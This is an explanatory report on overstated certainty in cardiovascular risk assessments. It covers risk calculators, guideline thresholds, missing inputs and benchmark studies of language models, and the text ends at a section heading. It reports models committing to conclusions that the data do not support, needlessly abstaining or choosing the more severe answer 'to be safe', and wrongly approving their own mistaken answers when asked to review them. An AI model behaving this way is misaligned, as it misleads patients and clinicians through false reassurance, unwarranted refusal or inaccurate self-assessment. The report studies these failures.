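# Overstated certainty in language models' cardiovascular risk assessments

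## What is a cardiovascular risk estimate, and when is its certainty overstated?

A cardiovascular risk estimate is the estimated probability that a person will have a heart attack or stroke within a set period, usually ten years. Physicians use it for people with no known heart or artery disease, mainly to decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. More exactly, ten-year risk is the share of people with a given profile (age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and so on) expected to have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. At a ten-year risk of 8%, about eight of every 100 people with the same profile will have one in that time.

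For decades the figure came from a published equation. People now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or piece of a word). *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review by Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026), describes patients who use these models for information or lifestyle advice, sometimes through a health app, and clinicians who use them for help with a decision. Clinicians have some reason to want help, because fewer than half of physicians regularly use a validated risk calculator, according to surveys the review cites, and unaided judgement underestimates the risk of nearly two-thirds of high-risk patients.

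A language model can call a patient "low risk" even when half the inputs that a risk equation requires are missing. Physicians who read such answers object that some sound more certain than the patient's data justify. Judging this objection requires knowing how certain anyone could be from those data.

### The calculators

The Framingham Risk Score was the first widely used cardiovascular risk calculator, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. It combines age, sex, total cholesterol, HDL ("good") cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, smoking and diabetes to estimate the ten-year risk of coronary disease alone. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which American researchers published in 2013, added race to the inputs and stroke to the outcome.

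Europe's calculator, SCORE2, uses the fewest inputs: sex, age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* (Komnianou, Kyriakoulis and colleagues, 2025) reports that SCORE2's developers used data from 677,684 people in 13 countries, then adjusted the calculator for four groups of countries, from low to very high background risk. Two people with identical measurements can therefore get different risk estimates in different countries. SCORE2 covers ages 40 to 69, and separate versions exist for older people and for people with diabetes.

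The newest of the four is PREVENT, from the American Heart Association. It drops race and adds kidney function and statin use. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* also lists three optional inputs: long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. According to Blumenthal (2026) in *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, the current American guideline on blood fats, PREVENT was based on a sample of about 3.3 million adults, compared with roughly 25,000 for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

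Despite their size, none of the four includes lipoprotein(a), a largely inherited blood fat. According to the figures in Blumenthal, a concentration of 250 nmol/L roughly doubles a person's risk compared with the population median. Physicians are supposed to consider factors such as lipoprotein(a), family history and inflammatory disease after the calculation.

### From a percentage to a treatment

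A guideline sorts the percentage into a risk category, which guides treatment. In March 2026, a new American guideline replaced the 2018 one and switched from the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT (American Heart Association, *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, 2026). In Europe, the *2025 Focused Update of the 2019 ESC/EAS Guidelines* (Mach, Koskinas and colleagues, 2025) added SCORE2 to the guideline on blood fats. The categories are listed on the European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP* page. A separate European guideline on prevention, from 2021, uses SCORE2 with thresholds that depend on age. The overview session in the European Society of Cardiology's *ESC Congress 2026 Scientific Programme* (2026) includes no new guidelines on either subject.

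| Calculator and guideline | Categories of ten-year risk | Where 8% falls |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT, American guideline of 2026 | low under 3%; borderline 3% to under 5%; intermediate 5% to under 10%; high 10% and over | intermediate |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, earlier American guidelines | low under 5%; borderline 5% to under 7.5%; intermediate 7.5% to under 20%; high 20% and over | intermediate |
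| SCORE2, European update of 2025 | low under 2%; moderate 2% to under 10%; high 10% to under 20%; very high 20% and over | moderate |
| SCORE2, European prevention guideline of 2021, ages 50 to 69 | low to moderate under 5%; high 5% to under 10%; very high 10% and over | high |
| SCORE2, European prevention guideline of 2021, under 50 | low to moderate under 2.5%; high 2.5% to under 7.5%; very high 7.5% and over | very high |

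So an 8% risk can be labelled anything from "moderate" to "very high". The table compares labels for a given percentage rather than for a given patient, because the calculators would seldom give one person the same figure. For an identical profile, PREVENT tends to give a figure 40% to 50% lower than the Pooled Cohort Equations do. A risk category is therefore hard to interpret unless the answer also names the calculator and the guideline.

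In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton set out the treatment advice for each American risk category. Physicians should start a statin when the risk is 5% or higher, and a high-intensity statin when it is 10% or higher. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after a discussion with the patient. Below 3%, the advice is mostly about lifestyle, with exceptions that matter later in this report. In European practice, treatment depends on both the risk category and the patient's level of LDL cholesterol, the fraction that builds up in artery walls.

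To derive the 3% threshold, Blumenthal's committee assumed that a moderate-intensity statin cuts the risk of an event by 35%. For people at 3% risk, that is 0.03 × 0.35, or about 0.0105 events avoided per person, so physicians must treat about 95 people for ten years to prevent one event. At 10% risk, they must treat about 29. The committee then compared the number treated to prevent one event with the number treated for each new case of diabetes that the statin causes. The two numbers are equal at a risk of about 3% for a moderate-intensity statin and about 7% for a high-intensity one. Above those points the committee expects benefit to exceed harm, though it concedes that a case of diabetes and a heart attack are not equally severe. The threshold is therefore a judgement about when a drug is worth taking. Mach and colleagues call such cut-offs "in part, arbitrary" and stress that risk is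 a continuum.

### Chance, doubt about the figure, and missing inputs

Suppose a calculator gives a woman a ten-year risk of 8%. Three things about her future are uncertain, and readers of risk estimates often confuse them.

One is chance. Even if 8% is exactly right, nobody knows whether she will be among the eight who have the event or the 92 who don't. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that a physician explain a risk by describing 100 people with the same characteristics and how many of them would have the event. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* is stricter. In its cardiovascular example, an estimate of 11% describes only 100 such people, not the patient, and the count in another 100 might be 10 or 12.

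The 8% is itself uncertain, because researchers fit the equation to one sample and another sample would have given a somewhat different equation. Riley and colleagues complain that most calculators print one number with no interval to show this uncertainty. They illustrated the problem with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, rather than ten-year risk. When they built the model from 500 patients instead of 40,830, one patient's estimated risk was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

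The big cardiovascular calculators rest on far larger samples, so this sort of error is small for them. But a narrow confidence interval does not cover every source of error, such as the choice of variables. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt the British calculator QRISK2 from the records of about 3.9 million people in England and then extended it step by step. For women whose risk was between 9% and 10% in the first version, the ordinary confidence interval ran from 9.1% to 9.9%. Under the fullest version, the middle 95% of the same women had risks from 4.4% to 16.3%. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients hardly changed between versions (0.86 to 0.87), so it was little help in choosing between them. Much of the change in risk came from adding one factor, the steady fall in cardiovascular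 disease over the calendar years, and a calculator that allowed for it would remove some of the spread.

Missing inputs are the remaining source of uncertainty, and the one a physician can most easily reduce. QRISK replaces a missing cholesterol or blood pressure value with the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, and the resulting percentage looks just like one based on measured values. In Pate and colleagues' data, fewer than four in ten records included a cholesterol ratio. A blood test can supply a missing cholesterol value, but no blood test can tell the woman at 8% which group she belongs to. Some missing information also determines whether a calculator applies. The developers of SCORE2 used data from people who were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, and Mach and colleagues warn against using it for people who are. If nobody has asked whether a patient takes statins,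 the estimate may come from the wrong calculator.

How much the uncertainty in a risk estimate matters depends on where the treatment thresholds lie. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a 10% threshold for statins. With that threshold, an interval from 30% to 95% leads to the same prescription throughout, despite being very wide, because every value in it is above 10%. A narrower interval from 5% to 30% leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

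### What "high risk" and "low risk" claim

Calling a patient "high risk" is often a more modest claim than it sounds. In the American scheme, high risk begins at a 10% chance of an event within ten years, so a physician who tells a man at 12% that he is at high risk expects 88 of 100 such men to go ten years without one. The label can also rest on a single measurement. Under the European scheme, a total cholesterol above 8 mmol/L or a blood pressure of 180/110 or more puts a person at high risk, whatever the other values are.

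No single measurement can establish that someone is at low risk. Suppose a 45-year-old man gives his age and says he does not smoke, but his blood pressure and cholesterol have never been measured. Calling him low-risk assumes that the unknown values are favourable, or at least not bad enough to put him in a higher risk category. That may well be true, but it is an assumption presented as a finding. If it is wrong, he may put off the tests that would have shown it.

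A low ten-year risk estimate can be correct and still mislead a 40-year-old, because it covers only a short part of their life. *Redox-Driven Precision Medicine for Life-Course Prevention of Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome* describes this danger as false reassurance among younger adults with a low short-term but high lifetime risk. The exceptions below 3% apply to such cases. Khan and Eaton consider a statin reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk if their 30-year risk reaches 10% or their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL. Telling such a person that they have nothing to worry about would be false reassurance, even if their ten-year risk is low.

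An answer overstates certainty when its wording or a number in it conveys more confidence than the data available at the time justify. The answer given to the 45-year-old man was overstated even if he reaches 55 in good health. Calling a risk "high" can also overstate certainty, for instance when an answer implies that someone with a 12% risk will have a heart attack. This standard comes from guidelines and studies of calculators, and none of those discussed above tested how language models word their answers.

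### Calibration and discrimination

Risk estimates can be judged on their calibration and their discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. If a calculator gives 1,000 people a risk of 10% and about 100 of them have an event, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 do, its estimate is nearly twice the actual rate. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly. If one person went on to have a heart attack and another did not, a calculator that discriminates well will usually have given the first person the higher risk.

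A calculator can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every estimate from a well-calibrated calculator, for example, would ruin its calibration but leave the ranking of patients unchanged. Similarly, according to Blumenthal, the American calculators PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations discriminate about equally well, but the older Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated many people's risk, and PREVENT is much better calibrated.

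Both ideas carry over to a language model's confidence in its own answers. If a model attaches "90% sure" to 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right, and its right answers should tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Overconfidence is the failure of calibration in one direction: stated confidence that exceeds actual accuracy across many answers. It is a property of the whole set, whereas a reader can find overstated certainty in a single reply. (The formulas belong with the methods of measurement, further on.)

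A language model's reply can contain two percentages that are easy to confuse. In "Your ten-year risk is 8%, and I am 95% confident of this," 8% is the estimated risk and 95% is the model's stated confidence in that estimate. Researchers need ten years of follow-up in many patients to check whether the risk estimates are calibrated, but to check the stated confidence they need only a set of questions with known answers, such as the output of a risk calculator.

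### Where a model's certainty shows

Most people see a model's certainty only in its wording. From the same facts, a model can write "She is clearly at low risk" or "her risk may be low, but I would need her blood pressure." Hedging words such as "may" and "probably" have no fixed numerical value, so two readers can interpret them differently. The model can also give its confidence as a number, usually because someone asked for one. A model's stated confidence is the certainty it expresses in its output, whether in words or numbers.

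Token probability is the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. A developer with access to these values might see 0.97 for "low" and 0.02 for "moderate". The 0.97 measures how strongly the model favours "low" at that point in the sentence. It does not mean that 97% of such patients will stay well, or that the category is right 97% of the time, though researchers can test how closely token probability matches the category's accuracy. Token probability can also differ from the stated confidence, which is all the patient sees. For example, a model can write "probably low" even when it gives "low" a probability of 0.97.

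## How much certainty can the available variables support?

A reader can check whether an answer about one patient claims too much without waiting ten years for the outcome. The reader lists the missing inputs, tries every combination of their plausible values, and sees whether the conclusion changes. If it stays the same, the conclusion is determinable, and an answer can state it without qualification. If it changes, an unqualified statement is a premature commitment, meaning a definite conclusion that the known inputs do not determine. A model can avoid this through abstention, which means declining to give a conclusion or asking for more data first. Needless abstention also does harm, because waiting for a test that cannot alter the conclusion may delay treatment.

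### A chest-pain score with one result missing

The test is easiest to follow with the HEART score, which emergency physicians use for patients with chest pain. It predicts events over the following weeks rather than the next ten years. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* reports that physicians at a Dutch community hospital chose the score's five items from experience and the medical literature.

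| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | slightly suspicious | moderately suspicious | highly suspicious |
| ECG (electrical tracing of the heart) | normal | non-specific changes | marked ST depression, a sign of poor blood supply |
| Age | under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
| Risk factors, such as smoking or diabetes | none | one or two | three or more |
| Troponin | within the normal limit | one to three times the limit | three times the limit or more |

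A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high. *Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients* reports that in the original study, 2.5% of low-risk patients had a heart attack, died or needed a procedure on their heart arteries, compared with 20.3% of moderate-risk and 72.7% of high-risk patients. A later study by the same group at several hospitals found lower rates of 0.99%, 11.6% and 65.2%.

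Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Suppose a patient has 3 points from the other four items and the troponin result has not come back. The result will add 0, 1 or 2 points, so the patient's risk will be low if the total stays at 3 and moderate if it rises to 4 or 5. In the original study, physicians sent low-risk patients home and admitted moderate-risk ones, so the decision may depend on the missing result. A patient with 4 known points will end up with 4, 5 or 6, which are all moderate, so an answer can include the category before the result arrives.

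| Points without troponin | Possible total | Strongest sentence the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 3 | "The HEART category is low whatever the troponin test shows." |
| 2 or 3 | 2 to 5 | "The category is low or moderate, and the troponin result will decide." |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | "The category is moderate whatever the troponin test shows." |
| 5 or 6 | 5 to 8 | "The category is moderate or high, and the troponin result will decide." |
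| 7 or 8 | 7 to 10 | "The category is high whatever the troponin test shows." |

Every row is missing the same item, but the risk category is uncertain in only some of them, depending on how far the known points are from a threshold. A rule against naming a category while any item is missing would therefore prevent many correct answers.

Although the available variables can determine the risk label, the physician may need more than the label. A patient with 1 known point stays in the low category even if the troponin comes back at several times the normal limit. A physician would still order the test, because a raised troponin in someone with chest pain is itself evidence of a heart attack.

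Real notes often lack the facts needed to determine the HEART category. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), whose software applies this test automatically, examined 584 published case reports and five scores. The documented facts determined the category in 52% of reports overall, but in only 13% of the HEART reports. The case reports weren't written to supply a score, so a hospital's own notes might determine the category more often.

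### A ten-year risk with inputs missing

The same test works on a calculator that gives a percentage. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the PREVENT formulas in full. The one for heart attack and stroke, which the American guideline on blood fats uses, adds up the weighted inputs to get a number x and then converts it:

risk = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Take a 55-year-old man with an HDL cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L, a systolic blood pressure of 130, healthy kidneys (a filtration rate of 90), no diabetes, and no statin or blood pressure drug. The formula counts most inputs from a reference value, and this man sits at the reference values, so most of the terms are zero. What remains is

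x = −3.5007 + 0.1659 × (non-HDL cholesterol − 3.5) + 0.3957 if he smokes,

where non-HDL cholesterol is total cholesterol minus HDL, in mmol/L.

Suppose he does not smoke and his total cholesterol is unknown. A plausible range is 130 to 320 mg/dL (3.4 to 8.3 mmol/L), the one that *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* uses. At the bottom of the range x is −3.74 and his ten-year risk is 2.3%. At the top x is −2.92 and the risk is 5.1%. That takes him from the low category through borderline to the very edge of intermediate, where American physicians should start a statin. (Someone who has never had a cholesterol test would lack the HDL value too, which would widen the range.)

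The risk reaches 3%, the upper limit of the low category, at a total cholesterol of about 191 mg/dL. That is an ordinary value, so his missing result could easily fall on either side of it. His risk would reach 5% only at about 315 mg/dL, which is rare. The strongest statement the available variables support is something like "Your ten-year risk is between about 2% and 5%, which is low or borderline, unless your cholesterol is extremely high. A blood test would show which."

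If his total cholesterol is known to be 4.8 mmol/L but nobody has asked whether he smokes, the risk is 2.9% for a non-smoker and 4.3% for a smoker. The category is again low or borderline, but this time asking him is enough to determine which. If both his cholesterol and smoking status are unknown, the risk ranges from 2.3% to 7.4%.

For a non-smoking man of 40 whose other values are the same, ten-year risk varies only from 0.8% to 2.1% across the whole range of cholesterol. An answer can therefore classify his risk as low without a blood test, but ruling out a statin requires one, because a high LDL cholesterol could still justify the drug. Each conclusion in an answer needs its own check.

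The available variables support less certainty about the 45-year-old non-smoker described earlier, who has never had his blood pressure or cholesterol measured. With the same HDL and kidney function, a total cholesterol between 130 and 320 mg/dL and a systolic pressure between 90 and 200, his risk could be anywhere from 0.7% to 11.2%, a range that covers all four American categories. But the upper end requires extreme values of both, and even a cholesterol of 240 mg/dL with a blood pressure of 150 leaves him at 2.9%, just inside the low category. "Probably low, but have your blood pressure and cholesterol measured" is therefore a fair answer, while "low" on its own is premature. The test finds values that would overturn a conclusion but doesn't estimate how likely they are. That likelihood has to be judged separately and expressed by hedging.

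Some missing variables add much more uncertainty than others. *Systematic examination* varied one input at a time across its range for an otherwise average 50-year-old man, using the version of PREVENT that also counts heart failure. His ten-year risk ranged from 2.6% to 4.1% with total cholesterol, from 2.3% to 11.9% with blood pressure, and from 3.0% to 17.1% with kidney function. A model that flags missing cholesterol but assumes a normal blood pressure therefore overlooks the larger source of uncertainty.

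A physician without a laboratory can also use a risk calculator that needs no blood tests. In *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores*, Mahajan, Mallinson and colleagues (2026) studied 2,465 adults in rural India. They compared the World Health Organization's laboratory-based risk charts with a version that replaces cholesterol and diabetes with body mass index. Both versions gave a median risk of 6% for men and 3% for women, and their risk categories mostly agreed. Agreement among the women was to be expected, because each version put about 97% of them at low risk. The versions agreed less about who was at high risk, with the laboratory version putting 40 men in that category and the other version 21. The version without blood tests also underestimated the risk of people with diabetes by 4.2 percentage points on average. An answer based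 on this version can give a definite risk category, provided it names the chart and the person is not known to have diabetes.

### Can language models tell when the data suffice?

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the same reasoning. It uses 16 medical scores that each have a threshold T, such as the number of points at which a disease counts as severe. For each case, S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow. The case is determinable if S_min ≥ T, because the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing items are, or if S_max < T, because the patient cannot meet it. If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the case is undeterminable and the right response is to abstain.

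One of the scores is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Two points mean high risk, and an earlier stroke is worth two. A 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and an earlier stroke is therefore at high risk even if the description omits diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure. If the description also omitted whether he had had a stroke, his score could be anything from 0 to 5.

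A physician with ten years' experience wrote and labelled 94 cases: 32 complete, 30 incomplete but determinable, and 32 undeterminable. None of the benchmark's 16 scores calculates ten-year risk, and the only three that concern the heart are for atrial fibrillation. The benchmark therefore tests the reasoning step that a cardiovascular risk answer needs, but on other medical material. It also includes incomplete cases that can still be determined, whereas in most earlier tests, any missing information was a reason to abstain.

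Watanabe and colleagues first asked eight models to explain each score. They then tested each model only on cases for scores it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules cannot account for its mistakes. The model had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The researchers used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a cautious one that also warned of terrible consequences for any mistake and told the model to abstain when unsure.

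| Model | Premature commitment, plain prompt | Premature commitment, cautious prompt | Errors on determinable cases, plain prompt | Errors on determinable cases, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 43% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57% | 11% | 11% |
| o3-pro | 66% | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 30% | 18% | 14% |
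| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 14% | 19% | 38% |
| All eight together | 56% | 36% | 11% | 14% |

With complete information, every model was right at least 93% of the time. When the available information could not settle a case, the eight models together still gave a definite verdict in 126 of 226 answers under the plain prompt. They abstained needlessly much less often, in at most 24 of 214 answers on determinable cases under the same prompt. That figure counts all errors on those cases, some of which may have been wrong verdicts.

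Across models and prompts, better performance on undeterminable cases tended to accompany worse performance on determinable ones (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues infer that reducing premature commitment "inevitably" increases needless abstention. Llama 4 Maverick's results fit that inference, but under the cautious prompt Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro committed prematurely much less often without making more errors on determinable cases. The trade-off therefore looks like a tendency that some models can at least partly avoid.

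The step-by-step answers show that in 102 of 125 errors the model had filled a gap with a plausible value. One case concerned a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas, a condition that counts as severe when at least three of eight criteria are met. Four of his results were normal and four were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro correctly stated that three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal for the condition to count as severe, but still answered "Not met". In another 18 errors the model either abstained just because a value was missing or chose the more severe conclusion to be safe. GPT-5.2, for example, declined to call a newborn's condition normal because its muscle tone had not been described, although the known items already added up to the required 7 points.

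The researchers showed each model its own answer in a new session and asked whether it was correct, but this did not help. Under the plain prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to the undeterminable cases, of which 11 were right.

Allowing only three answers makes the models look somewhat worse than they might in conversation. About the man with the inflamed pancreas, a careful physician could say "Not severe, unless at least three of the four missing tests are abnormal", which is true and more useful than "Unable to determine", but the models were not allowed to give that answer. The newest of the eight models dates from December 2025, so the results are also a year old in a fast-moving field. Vera Zúñiga tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,200 invented emergency cases, some involving the HEART score. It had the list of inputs, a calculator and a simulated clinician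 to question, and it answered too early in only 0.2% of cases. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong or vague replies, the rate rose to 2.7%. Her test differed from *ClinDet-Bench* in both the model and the help provided, so it is unclear which explains the low rates.

### What remains uncertain when every input is known

Even when every input is known, two calculators may give different results for the same person. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, compared the old and new American systems in 6,098 people from MESA, a long-running study of adults who were 45 to 84 at the start. When they replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations and their thresholds with PREVENT and the 2026 thresholds, 29.4% of the participants changed category, with 16.4% moving down and 13.1% moving up.

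Much of this disagreement arises because the older equations are known to overestimate risk. In each of their risk categories, only 50% to 64% of the predicted events occurred, compared with 81% to 115% for PREVENT. (This comparison favors PREVENT because its developers had used MESA data.) The results also depend on which version of PREVENT is used. The figures above come from the version with the optional inputs, whereas the basic version moved 10.9% of people to a lower risk category and 16.7% to a higher one.

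European calculators can disagree more sharply. *Clinically Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* measured how well pairs of calculators agreed on who was high-risk, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.094 between SCORE2 and REGICOR, a Spanish calculator, and 0.567 between SCORE2 and a version of the Framingham score. *Comparative evaluation of ASCVD, SCORE-2, and HEARTS risk scores in Colombian adults* found kappa values between 0.08 and 0.49 for three calculators.

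The printed chart and online tool for SCORE2 can give the same person different results, because the chart rounds age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The European guideline on prevention treats the two as interchangeable. Hageman, Kaptoge and colleagues (2025), in *Using SCORE2 with a risk chart or online calculator*, applied both to about 978,000 people in England. Of these, 6.3% qualified for treatment by the chart and 4.0% by the online tool, a difference of some 22,000 people. A model that reports a SCORE2 category near a threshold should include the method it used.

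Calculators are also less accurate in some populations than in others. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports a calibration ratio for each population, where 1 means that predicted and actual events match. The ratio was 0.84 for non-Hispanic White patients and 1.39 for Korean patients, so the same equation erred in opposite directions. In China, according to *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, PREVENT was accurate for women but underestimated men's risk. The evidence on Black Americans conflicts. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* cites recent studies in which PREVENT underestimated risk for Black Americans, veterans, and people without insurance. But Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found it well calibrated for the Black participants in MESA,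 who were older than those in a study that found the opposite.

It is also unclear which risk the percentage describes. Many people start a statin during the ten years, which lowers the number of events researchers observe, but a patient deciding whether to take one wants to know the risk without it. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* reports results separately for people who never took a statin during follow-up. Among those with a PREVENT-predicted risk of 7.5% to under 10%, the observed risk was 13.5%, which is categorized as high rather than intermediate. The Pooled Cohort Equations came closer for these patients, although they generally overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. People who stay off statins differ in other ways from those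 who take them, so 13.5% is only a rough guide to any one patient's untreated risk.

The calculators also leave out facts a physician can obtain, such as family history. Among MESA participants whom PREVENT placed in the low or borderline category, 3.1% of those with a family history of early heart disease had an event within ten years, compared with 1.7% of those without. The difference is worth mentioning to a patient, but the average risk is low in both groups.

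Coronary calcium makes a bigger difference. A CT scan measures these deposits in the heart's arteries, and a score of 100 or more indicates a substantial amount. Among people in the low category, where PREVENT predicts a risk under 3%, Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found an event rate of 0.9% in those with no calcium and 7.0% in those with a score of 100 or more. The second figure is imprecise, but its entire 95% interval (3.8% to 12.4%) lies above the low category's 3% limit. Nearly one in five of the low-risk participants had a score that high. In a Brazilian cohort, *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* found that PREVENT gave 51.4% of the people with such scores a risk below 5%.

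The American Heart Association recommends a coronary calcium scan when needed, especially for people at borderline or intermediate risk, so most people in the low category will never learn their calcium score. For a woman with complete data and a calculated risk of 2%, the strongest statement the data support is therefore "Your ten-year risk is about 2% according to PREVENT, which the American guideline classes as low. This estimate does not include your family history or any calcium in your arteries."

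## How accurate are language models at estimating cardiovascular risk?

A language model may not give the same percentage as the calculator, even when every input is known. If SCORE2 puts a 55-year-old woman's ten-year risk at 6% and a model answers 4%, the model's estimate is wrong. If the model's estimates are too low on average across many patients, they are biased, although some may be right. An answer of 6% would be correct, but if the woman's smoking status is missing from her notes, giving that figure without qualification would still overstate its certainty.

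These faults need different remedies. A calculator can replace a wrong figure, and researchers can correct a consistent bias by shifting every estimate, but neither step adds a warning when an input is missing.

The studies in this section measure error and bias. They mostly asked models for a number or a risk category, not for a confidence level, and did not ask physicians whether the wording sounded too certain. They matter here because a model's stated confidence should not exceed its accuracy. If a model picks the right category for two patients in three, its stated confidence should average about 67%.

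### The SCORE2 benchmark

The most direct evidence comes from a Portuguese study, *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on 30 invented outpatient notes, each in Portuguese and in English. Three cardiologists agreed on the correct category for each patient (low to moderate, high or very high) under the 2021 European prevention guideline. Twenty patients qualified for SCORE2. The other ten had a condition such as diabetes or existing artery disease, for which the guideline assigns a category without a SCORE2 calculation.

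The prompt told each model to list the patient's risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the percentage if it did, and choose a category. It did not include the SCORE2 formula or the thresholds, so the models had to recall both.

All eleven models extracted the traditional risk factors from the notes almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.97 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of facts a model found with the share of its findings that were right, and 1 is perfect.) They did much worse at choosing the risk category. The table shows their agreement with the cardiologists as a weighted kappa, which counts an error of two categories four times as heavily as an error of one. The last column covers only the 20 patients who qualified for SCORE2. It compares the model's own category with the one the researchers calculated by putting the model's extracted values into the SCORE2 formula.

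| Model | Agreement, all patients | Correct category | Too low | Too high | Off by two categories | Agreement, SCORE2 patients: own category → recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 0% | 0.61 → 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 58% | 34% | 4% | 0% | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 62% | 35% | 3% | 0% | 0.52 → 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 63% | 10% | 27% | 2% | 0.60 → 0.90 |
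| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 57% | 23% | 20% | 0% | 0.44 → 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.57 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.56 | 52% | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0.48 → 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 3% | 0.45 → 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.45 | 53% | 37% | 10% | 7% | 0.27 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 58% | 37% | 3% | 8% | 0.32 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.40 | 42% | 47% | 7% | 13% | 0.15 → 0.87 |

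With only 30 patients, the ranking of the models is uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.15 to 0.63 for GPT-5 Nano. The gain from recalculation is much clearer, since every model improved and the weakest improved most. Six models ended at exactly 0.90, which suggests that the remaining disagreement was between the formula and the cardiologists' judgement rather than in how the models had read the notes.

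Ten of the eleven models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. The choice of patients explains some of this, because twelve of the 30 were already in the top category, where an error can only be downward, and only five were in the bottom one. But the models' percentage estimates, which have no such ceiling, were also too low. On average, every model's figure was between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points below the SCORE2 figure, and only GPT-4o's difference could plausibly be due to chance. This bias is likely to give false reassurance.

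Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, probably because it misjudged which patients SCORE2 applies to rather than because it miscalculated. It wrongly excluded 55% of the patients who qualified, sometimes because of conditions that the guideline does not exclude. When it did give a percentage, its estimates were slightly too low on average, like those of the other models.

The models' risk estimates were off by an average of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model. For people aged 50 to 69, the guideline's high-risk category runs from 5% to under 10%, so an error of two or three points will often put someone in the wrong category.

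In some answers, the risk category also contradicted the percentage. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3) gave a percentage for every patient who qualified, but the category matched it in only 68% to 78% of their answers. For a 55-year-old, such an answer might read "6%, low to moderate risk" when 6% counts as high. A reader who knows the thresholds could catch this, but most patients don't know them and would remember the label.

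It is unclear how much of this inaccuracy reflects poor medical judgement. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examines a well-known benchmark of 55 medical calculators, on which the best directly prompted model on a public leaderboard scored 34.8%. The paper concludes that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can recall a formula and do decimal arithmetic unaided. The SCORE2 benchmark set a similar task, so its results describe a model working from memory. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* reports that connecting a model to an external calculator can improve its numerical accuracy. A later section covers such systems.

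### A missing smoking status, and a comparison with physicians

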